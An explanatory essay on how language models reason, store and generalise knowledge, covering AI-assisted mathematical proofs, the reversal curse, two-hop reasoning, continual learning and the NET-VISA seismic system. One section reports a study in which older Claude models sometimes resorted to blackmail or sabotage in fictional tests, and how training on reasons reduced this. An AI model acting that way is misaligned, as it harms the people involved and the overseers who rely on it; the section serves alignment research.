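On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version. Suppose each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x). The actual number of primes up to n differs from the number we would then expect by at most about the square root of n, apart from logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000,000, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference of 129 is well below the square root of n, which is 1,000.

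*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language. A computer can check such a proof, but someone also has to make sure that it proves the right statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports the results of both checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Several independent programs then accepted the proof.

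Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of deep learning, accepts the result in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but argues that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have found it unaided. He also calls the proof inelegant, citing a length of 250,000 pages, but Alpöge admitted three days after the announcement that this number was a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines.

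The guidance was real, and Alpöge's account shows roughly who contributed what. The proof derives from an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis, proved in the twentieth century, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so there are at most 100 solutions. If the polynomial is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most ten. This repetition is called multiplicity, which can be found by differentiating. Nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers, which have no derivative in the ordinary sense.

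Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account and dates the first step to 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result. Alpöge recognised it as Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity. He then found a simplified setting where two quite different ideas worked together, and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for primes. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity there with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. A sum over the numbers up to X needs about √X lifts, so a sum over the first million numbers needs about a thousand. Alpöge wrote that such a suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Claude also did much of the technical work in an area that Alpöge says he has not mastered. They had the proof by 16 November.

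The Riemann hypothesis did have a similar solved case, which mathematicians had known for decades, but it was useful only to someone who understood why the old proof worked and could therefore tell what the new one was missing. Using it that way is much closer to learning from an explanation than to finding a pattern in 60 million examples. But the person seems to have done more to spot the analogy, and Claude more to make it hold. Marcus may be right that Claude could not have done this alone, though nobody has reported trying.

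### New algorithms

Other results of the same month needed much less guidance. In the minimum spanning tree problem, each possible connection in a network has a weight, such as the length of cable needed to join two towns, and the task is to connect all the points with the least total weight. A linear-time algorithm has a running time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that made random choices. The best algorithm without randomness was slower by a factor that grows with the network but never exceeds 4 for any network one could build. Theorists had tried for decades to remove that factor, although doing so makes no practical difference.

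*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Song, 2026), which Song wrote with Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman, removes it. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The three computer scientists checked the argument, then simplified it. They also chose the problem, but that matters less than it would for a new question, because every expert in the field knew it was open. Their statement is the best evidence against a general version of Marcus's view, since they had no obvious reason to play down their own part.

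The next day OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One concerns linear programming, which can be used to work out, for example, how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make to bring in the most money, when each uses a fixed amount of its limited flour and oven time. Previously known efficient algorithms may take more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so the limit on its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints.

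The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and a walk along its edges from one corner to the opposite corner takes 6 − 3 = 3 steps. The conjecture was that the longest such walk never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. Huiberts notes that experts disagreed about whether this was true, so the model had no expected answer to work towards. It is harder to judge how independently the model worked, because OpenAI did not disclose the prompt, the computing time or how much its researchers steered the model, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

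AI models have solved too many problems, of too many kinds, for their successes to be a few lucky matches between a model and a problem. Outsiders don't know how many problems the models failed to solve, because companies publish their successes. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released on a single day in October. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) reports major AI results in all areas of mathematics, many on questions he had posed or studied. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, produced by a deep network using written reasoning, that the permanent, an important function of a table of numbers, has no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications.

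### From proofs to cures

A proof in Lean is an explanation in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, because it derives a conclusion from a domain theory (the axioms and the existing library of mathematics) and records what the derivation used. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the main theorems depend, but only three axioms. The stacking proof needed about four facts. At least in mathematics and the theory of algorithms, networks that reason in writing can therefore do the reasoning half of explanation-based generalisation, at a level few people can match. Russell's third premise, that people explain a case with what they already know, no longer separates people from networks in these fields.

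There is also some evidence for the other half of explanation-based generalisation, keeping only what the explanation used and applying it to new cases. Alpöge's method also proves the hypothesis for a family of functions related to Riemann's original one, but nobody set this up as a test of learning from one example.

Pinker's objection fails here because a model can solve a problem without training on millions of similar solved problems. Russell's complaint about data is still partly right, because the models learned to produce these proofs from trillions of tokens of pretraining and a vast amount of practice on other problems, whereas a mathematician reads perhaps a few thousand papers in a career.

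Lean also contributed a great deal to the success. Aaronson reported on the day of the Riemann announcement that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, but that several without one had already failed. Rubinstein's attempt to write the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language, with the help of three AI systems, shows how much harder the work is without a proof checker. After two days the draft was 265 pages long and still depended on 13 unproved hypotheses.

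Even a perfect checker is of limited use if it checks the wrong thing. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave the model open problems from public collections, with about half an hour for each. It fully solved ten from one collection. However, it could search the internet, and a few of the answers across all the collections were already in the literature. Rybin also asked it to set the weights of a small image-recognition network to minimise a measure of error on the training images. The network got every training image right but only 70 per cent of new ones, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained in the usual way. The model had done what the prompt asked, but people care about accuracy on new images rather than the training error that it could check.

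Finding a cure for cancer is harder still. Known biological theory is too incomplete to prove that a drug will work, so a model can at best derive good candidates. Testing one in patients takes years, and nobody can run 5,000 trials to find the one idea in a thousand that is right. Better reasoning could reduce the number of bad candidates, and laboratories can check some parts of the work, such as predictions of a protein's shape. But we can infer little from a model's skill at proofs about how good its guesses will be where the theory is incomplete.

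Nor did Claude become a better mathematician by proving the Riemann hypothesis, because the work left its weights as they were.

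## Storing what has been worked out

The last step of explanation-based generalisation is to keep the derived rule for later use. Language models can now derive results that nobody knew before, but a model that can't keep its conclusions has to derive them again each time it needs them.

### Context, notes and weights

A language model has three places to keep a rule:

| Store | How the rule gets there | Main advantage | Main drawback |
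|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The model writes it, or someone puts it in the prompt | The model can use it at once | It lasts only as long as the conversation |
| External notes | Software saves text and adds it to later prompts | It lasts, and people can read and correct it | It helps only if the software finds it at the right moment |
| Weights | Training | It is available in every conversation, without a search | It is hard to add, check or remove |

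Notes already work fairly well. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) whose weights never change. After each task, the system turns the feedback into a short written insight and stores it. When the feedback was only "right" or "wrong", the agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as the baseline, which was the same system with a fixed set of documents to consult. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as the baseline and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. Insights collected with one model also helped other models. However, the agent attempted the same tasks more than once, so part of the gain came from remembering solutions rather than applying rules to new cases.

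Someone who understands Stepanov's use of multiplicity may see a use for it in a problem that shares no words with his. A search for notes on the new problem would probably miss Stepanov's idea, because the problem doesn't mention polynomials, and better software may not fix this. Such knowledge is most useful in the weights, where it can affect how the model processes every problem, but training is surprisingly bad at putting it there.

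### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. For some people the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. The researchers then asked about each person in both directions:

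| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model that had learned that Daphne Barrington directed a film failed to produce her name when asked who directed it. It gave her name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. More data, larger models and additional facts stated in both orders did not help. Yet when a prompt contains "A is B", models easily infer that B is A. They can apply the general rule, but training on a fact does not apply the rule to it. Gradient descent makes the film's title more likely after the director's name, but that step need not make the name more likely after the title.

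Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a parent for 79 per cent of them, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the developers may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. Many people who can name a celebrity's mother would also fail to name the celebrity if given only the mother's name.

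One remedy is to train on the text in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved answers to reversed questions. Other methods hide part of a sentence and train the network to fill it in from the words on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that these methods work only if the network has to predict, during training, the name that the reversed question asks for. Their measurements suggest that the network then stores the two directions as separate entries, where a person would treat them as one fact. This fits Russell's complaint about circuits well.

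A network may not have to store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) built a network that learns by predicting its own internal descriptions of things instead of the next word. It answered reversed questions without training on any reversed text, which they say no earlier network had done. The result suggests that failures on reversed questions are due partly to how language models are trained, and not only to circuits in general.

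### Facts that don't combine

A stored rule is of little use if the model can't combine it with anything else. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested the simplest combination, which takes two facts. They invented 693 sets of three names, each giving two facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked models questions that need both, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the sets, the training data included these questions with their answers, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243.

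All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In one pass, a network has to find Hay in an early layer and use that to find Showing in a later one, so the second fact is useless if it is stored in a layer before the one where Hay is found. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the middle ones, but this didn't help.

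The models did succeed in some cases when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. They also got about 20 per cent of questions right when one fact was invented (for example, that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala) and the other came from pretraining (that Martin Odersky created Scala). This rules out the simple explanation that a network can't combine two facts in one pass.

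Newer models are much better at it, at least with facts from pretraining. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer without written reasoning:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
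| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for the two newer models come from prompts that count from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute, and they raised Gemini's two-step score, which was 46 per cent without them. Nobody can switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, so there is a small chance that it used hidden reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

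The ability seems to take a lot of pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of a range of models on a very simple two-step question about years of birth. Most scored close to chance. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, got about half right, and most of their advantage vanished when 500 tokens of other text came first. The same models answered the one-step version almost perfectly.

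Facts that a model learns later, through fine-tuning, are still harder to combine. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives the example of teaching a model that a woman has become a citizen of Japan. The model correctly names her new country, but when asked for the head of state of her country, it may name the head of state of her old one. Shi traced the error to where the model stores the fact. The model needs a representation of Japan in its middle layers to find the head of state, but fine-tuning mostly changes what happens near the output, where the model chooses the word "Japan".

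Shi's remedy, called LEGIBLE, adds a term to the loss. It pulls the network's activity on the phrase "her country of citizenship" towards its activity when it reads about Japan. The tests used 213 questions that each combined a newly taught fact with one the model already knew:

| Source of the first fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
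| Fine-tuning with added practice questions | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

With LEGIBLE, the models combined new facts more often than facts they had learned in pretraining. The network could therefore already do the second step, but ordinary training had stored the first fact in a form that this step could not use. This counts against the view that circuits are simply a bad place to store knowledge. But the method only applies when the model already knows the second fact and a developer knows in advance which relation to strengthen.

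Changing the network's design has had mixed results. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested looped transformers that pass the intermediate name from the first loop to the second as if it were a word in the text. Two of the three versions combined unfamiliar facts almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When one of these networks was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts.

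Written reasoning removes much of the practical problem, because a model that writes "Russ is married to Hay" can then look up Hay. It helps less with reversal. To work out who directed a film, a model that has learned the film's name only after the director's would have to think of possible directors and check each one. Written reasoning also doesn't help when the model has no reason to think a stored fact is relevant.

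### The same facts in the prompt and in training

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two stores directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, then asked the same questions. The model answered nearly all the reversed questions about Berglund's fictional celebrities correctly from the prompt, and almost none after fine-tuning.

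The largest test used a real hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects, with every important word replaced by nonsense. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The model read that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and had to infer that gruds are rony. The wrong options also appeared in similar sentences in the documents, so the model could not choose by familiarity. As before, reading the documents in the prompt worked better overall than fine-tuning on them, though by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning even did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because the other facts about gruds provided indirect clues. Neither method did well when the only fact the documents gave about a category was the larger category it belonged to.

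This last result suggests that the prompt is an imperfect store. Guo, Zhu and colleagues, including Russell, found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) that language models tended to guess at random when the prompt contained distracting premises as well as the two they needed. A small transformer trained on the same kind of task also guessed for a long time, then suddenly reached 100 per cent accuracy, so models can evidently learn to ignore distractions. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model, but the reversal curse and the difference between the prompt and fine-tuning had already appeared in several families of models.

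### Working out the consequences before training

If a model reasons well about text in its prompt but learns poorly from the same text in training, a natural remedy is to let it reason first and then train it on the conclusions. One of Lampinen and colleagues' examples is the invented fact that trillips are taller than zax. Suppose another document states that zax are taller than femp. The model reads both and writes out what follows:

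| Step | Sentence for the training data |
|---|---|
| Start with the stated fact | Trillips are taller than zax. |
| Rephrase it | Trillips have greater height than zax. |
| Reverse it | Zax are shorter than trillips. |
| Combine it with the other document | Trillips are taller than femp. |
| Reverse the new conclusion | Femp are shorter than trillips. |

After training on all five sentences, the model can answer whether femp are shorter than trillips because the answer was in its training data. If its weights held only the two original facts, it would have to combine and reverse them in a single pass, and fine-tuned models do both badly. In Lampinen and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on the expanded data worked far better than fine-tuning on the original data, and often better than putting the documents in the prompt.

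The list of consequences grows quickly. If 100 species differ in height, 99 facts are enough to rank them, each comparing one species with the next tallest. Those facts imply 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 sentences if we count both directions. A program would need only the 99 facts and one rule, that if a is taller than b and b is taller than c, then a is taller than c. Training on consequences is thus like stating the rule for groups in Go as 47 million separate cases, except that the model writes the cases itself and needs only the 99 facts from outside. This weakens Russell's claim that there aren't enough examples, though storing the knowledge this way is as wasteful as he says.

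*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) applies the same idea to whole books and articles. The method lists the people, places and ideas in a text, then has a language model write about how they relate to one another. This turned 1.3 million tokens of text into 455 million. After training on the result, Llama 3 8B went from about 39 to 56 per cent on multiple-choice questions about the original texts, without having those texts in its prompt. This was 80 per cent of the improvement that came from letting it search the texts. Training on rephrased versions of the originals soon stopped helping. However, the larger GPT-4 wrote the synthetic text, so Llama was learning conclusions that another model had drawn.

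A false statement also has consequences, and a model that trains on them will spread the error. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) takes this into account. It sets out two aims for a model's beliefs:

- They should be coherent, so that statements the model considers likely do not contradict each other.
- They should be complete, so that if the model considers a statement likely, it also considers likely whatever follows from it.

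The model takes a starting sentence and generates statements that would follow from it and others that would contradict it. For instance, the false sentence "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" implies that the UK is famous for country music. The method then finds the most probable consistent set of statements and fine-tunes the model on it. A trusted source can override the model's own estimates of what is true. Without one, the check depends on those estimates, so a consistent set of mistakes would pass.

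*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) trains a model to write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, called a self-edit. Fine-tuning on the notes produces an updated copy, which then answers questions without the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to good answers. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy from 32.7 to only 33.5 per cent. Training on the model's own notes raised it to 39.7 per cent before reinforcement learning and 47 per cent after, slightly above the result with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. But as the model made one update after another, it got worse at answering questions about earlier passages.

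A developer can also train a model on a general rule without examples of its use. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models on the source code of short programs, then asked for the programs' outputs. The models could give some correct outputs even for programs whose outputs they had never seen, and did better when they could write out the steps. Training on code worked better than training on a description of the same procedure in English. According to the paper's subtitle, one instruction is worth 100 examples. This is close to storing a derived rule, but the models first needed training on other programs with worked examples before they could use programs they had seen only as source code.

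None of these methods guarantees that the model can use its new knowledge in ways the training text did not cover. Shi found that added practice questions helped only where the training text already contained the answer. This is why the questions made little difference in the table above.

### Training on reasoning that worked

The same approach works for skills. STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model on its own successful reasoning:

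1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question in a set with known answers.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model sees the right one and writes reasoning that leads to it.
3. The system keeps only reasoning that ends in the right answer.
4. The original model trains on what remains, and the cycle starts again with the improved version.

With STaR, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, scored 72.5 per cent on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. Without the second step, it scored 68.8 per cent. That step closely resembles explanation-based learning, because the model receives an example with its label and works out why the label is right, but it doesn't check the explanation against a theory. The test had five options per question, so lucky guesses with bad reasoning also entered the training data. Reinforcement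 learning on checked answers, the method behind R1, is the main successor to STaR and has the same weakness when only the final answer is checked.

Test-time training changes a model's weights for a single task. For an ARC-AGI puzzle with three examples, a system can hide one example and train the model to predict it from the other two. Three choices of example to hide and eight ways of rotating or mirroring the grids give 24 practice puzzles, and swapping colours produces many more. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues reported in 2024 that test-time training improved accuracy up to sixfold over a model with only ordinary fine-tuning. The updates went into a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that trains while the main network stays fixed. The system discarded the adapter after each puzzle, so what it learned from one puzzle did not help with later ones.

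In late 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues used test-time training to compress long texts into a network's weights as it reads. On a text of 128,000 tokens, their model predicted the next word as well as one that used attention over the whole text, and was 2.7 times as fast. It was worse at finding a particular detail. Storing a text in the weights usually seems to preserve its gist but not the exact words, which the context keeps.

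### One problem, many times

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on a single problem. The model had to find the wind speed that produces a force of 32 pounds on 4 square feet of sail, given that the force is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed, and that the force on 2 square feet is 4 pounds at 8 miles an hour.

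The constant is 4 ÷ (2 × 8³) = 1/256. The cube of the speed is therefore 32 × 256 ÷ 4 = 2,048, so the speed is about 12.7 miles an hour. The model attempted this problem repeatedly and received a reward for each right answer. Its score on a set of 500 varied competition problems rose from 36 to 73.6 per cent, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems.

The model can't have learned geometry or number theory from one problem about a sail, so this isn't learning from one example as Gordon Bower described it, though it resembles it. The rewarded answer, 12.8, was also slightly wrong. According to the researchers, all but 8.6 points of the improvement came from getting the model to present its answers in the expected form. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported soon afterwards that a related model improved by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Random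 rewards did little for models from other families. These results strongly suggest that the training brought out skills this family of models already had from pretraining.

Later work extends the effect but doesn't change this conclusion. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked even better. A single problem cannot contain the facts of three sciences, so the model must have learned them beforehand.

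Reinforcement learning may still be able to teach a model something new. Yang Yue found that the original models could solve just as many problems as the trained ones when given hundreds of attempts, but the training was fairly short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it then solved some problems that the original failed in every attempt they gave it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a position between the two, summarised in its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". A few better decisions can matter a great deal in a long chain of thought. If a proof depends on ten choices and the model makes each correctly one time in ten, it will succeed once in ten billion attempts. A model that succeeds so rarely already has the ability only in the sense that it could find the proof by chance.

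### Reasons and cases

An explanation-based learner stores what made the example true and discards the rest. Training on reasons as well as answers had a similar effect on the simulated agents in *Tell me why!*. It might also have one on language models, and the most striking recent evidence concerns conduct.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a fault in older Claude models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. In each test the model had a goal and an unethical way of achieving it. The researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of material and measured how often it took the unethical option:

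| Training material | Tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it acts well and discusses its reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on thousands of correct decisions in almost identical situations made little difference, but adding the reasons for them made a large difference. Training on conversations in which the AI gave advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that resembled the test, even though the AI never faced a dilemma of its own in those conversations. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader check of its behaviour.

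To produce the advice, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of its constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of unethical actions was 19 per cent. One could regard the constitution as a domain theory and each answer as an explanation that connects a case to it. But the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasons. Claude had also read a lot about ethics in pretraining, and the training may have mainly taught it when to apply what it knew.

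Success on this test did not always carry over to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on reasons therefore looks better than training on cases, but it doesn't reliably produce a rule that the model applies everywhere.

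### Learning without forgetting

Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill after deployment without losing what was already learned. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have known about since 1989. A network stores all its knowledge in the same weights, so a change that improves one thing can damage another. In PRODIGY, by contrast, a stored rule might slow the system down, but it could not make the other rules false.

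*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3 models learned twenty facts one after another. Whatever the training method, training on varied examples of a fact helped the models use it in new questions more than repeating the same example did. Later updates often stopped a model from using earlier facts. In some of these cases, the knowledge was still partly there, because the model gave the right answer a higher probability than it had before learning the fact.

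Developers can reduce forgetting by making smaller changes to the weights, for example with low-rank adapters, or by rehearsal, which mixes old material into the new training. *CLaaS* (2026) uses rehearsal of past experience for a model that learns from feedback on its work after deployment. The paper also cites evidence that larger language models forget more. Rehearsal is effective but takes a lot of computation, since the amount to rehearse grows as the model learns more.

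A network can also lose its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy was up to 89 per cent on early tasks but fell to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about the same as a network without hidden layers. Over time, many units stopped responding to any input. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly gives new random weights to a few of the least useful units. Networks trained this way kept learning throughout the experiment. The networks were small, and the experiment measured how well they learned each new task, not whether they remembered the old ones.

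Sutton and Khurram Javed have argued that such learning will always be necessary because the world is far larger than any system in it, so no amount of pretraining could cover everything a system will meet. Their argument is a more general form of Russell's point about the shortage of examples.

Commercial developers have another reason to leave the weights alone. Once they have tested a model for safety and customers have built products on it, any change to the weights puts those tests in doubt. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes a solution for models that store each weight as a 4-bit code. A range of exact values rounds to each code, so a system can adjust the weights within these ranges without changing the released file. The paper proves that training keeps the weights within their ranges, and measures how much the model learns against how much it forgets. But the safety tests assessed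 the model's behaviour, which may change as the model learns even if the file stays the same.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the problem is more fundamental than storage. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and does nearly as well, and he expected that student to have the better career. He also suggested that a very capable system might start work more like a bright teenager than an expert, and learn its job after deployment.

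The newest models have weakened the first part of this criticism, since they can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, but they have not answered the second. A person who starts a job in January is much better at it by June, and what they learn in one task changes how they approach the next without looking anything up. A language model can come close to this with good notes, but its weights improve only when the developer trains a new version, usually on material from many sources at once.

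## Systems that learn programs or use stated knowledge

Critics of circuits would avoid catastrophic forgetting by keeping knowledge outside a network's weights. They would store it as programs or statements in logic, which people can read and correct one line at a time. A learner can also search for a new program that fits its examples. Since a short program can cover any number of cases, a few examples may be enough to find the right program.

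Strict logic works poorly with noisy data, so Russell favours probabilistic programming. A probabilistic program includes random choices and describes how a set of data could have come about. A general-purpose algorithm then infers from the real data which choices most probably produced it. Russell's 2022 essay uses the example of a system that monitors for nuclear tests.

### Fourteen statements about earthquakes

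The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. To detect violations, stations around the world record vibrations in the ground, and a data centre in Vienna works out which earthquakes and explosions caused them. This is hard, according to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013), because about 120 seismic stations report many thousands of detections a day, and up to 90 per cent are false. The centre's older program, which groups detections by rules of thumb, missed nearly a third of the events that mattered, and about half of the events it reported were not real. A large team of analysts corrected its lists.

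NET-VISA starts from a description of how events cause detections. The slides for Russell's Berkeley lecture give a short version in fourteen statements, which include the following:

- Events happen at random times, at a certain average rate.
- Nearly all of them follow the map of past earthquakes, but one in a thousand can happen anywhere on Earth.
- Each step up in magnitude makes events ten times rarer.
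- A station's chance of detecting an event depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance.
- A wave arrives at the time of the event plus its travel time through the Earth, with some random error.
- Each station also reports false detections at its own rate.

Every statement applies to any event and any station, so the program has the "for every" that Russell finds missing in circuits. To interpret a day's detections, NET-VISA looks for the set of events that makes this product largest:

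P(events) × P(detections | events)

The second factor lets the program use missing detections as evidence. Suppose three detections fit a possible event, but two nearby stations, each with a 90 per cent chance of detecting such an event, reported nothing. The two missing detections multiply the probability by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the three detections probably have some other cause. Older methods typically ignored stations that detected nothing.

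Arora and colleagues tested both programs on a week of data that they had not used to fit the model, and took the analysts' list as correct:

| Events | Number | Older program found | NET-VISA found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |
| Magnitude above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| Magnitude 3 to 4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| Detecting stations on every side | 55 | 100% | 100% |
| Detecting stations all in one quarter of the compass | 244 | 48.8% | 77.0% |
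| Deeper than 400 km | 31 | 65% | 55% |

NET-VISA missed about 60 per cent fewer events without reporting more false ones. As Russell's argument predicts, knowledge helped most where there was least data. The last row may show the harm done by a wrong statement. The model assumed that all depths were equally likely, although deep earthquakes happen only in certain regions. However, 31 events are too few to be sure. NET-VISA also found real events that the analysts had missed. Denser local networks recorded 132 events in the continental United States. The analysts' list included 3 per cent of these, and NET-VISA's included 14.4 per cent.

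The geophysics greatly reduced the need for training data but did not remove it. Arora and colleagues fitted the settings for each station to two and a half months of past data. Where a station had few records, its settings stayed close to the average for all stations. The table of travel times also summarises decades of earlier measurements. The comparison was with a hand-tuned program, so it is not evidence of how a deep network trained on the same data would have done.

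According to Russell, the first version of the model took only a few minutes to write. Making it useful took years, partly because the search for the best explanation is slow. Processing a week of data took four and a half days on one processor core, and keeping up with the aftershocks of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake required a machine with 160 cores.

Russell's slides overstate NET-VISA's role when they call it "the operational system" for the treaty. Since January 2018, analysts have first reviewed the older program's list and then looked at extra events from NET-VISA, according to Ali, Qorbani and colleagues in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*. The analysts' full list grew by 4.6 per cent, or about seven events a day. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that by September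 2025 the centre was adding NET-VISA's events to its standard lists. They were also fitting the model to five to ten years of data, so even a system built on stated knowledge can benefit from more examples.

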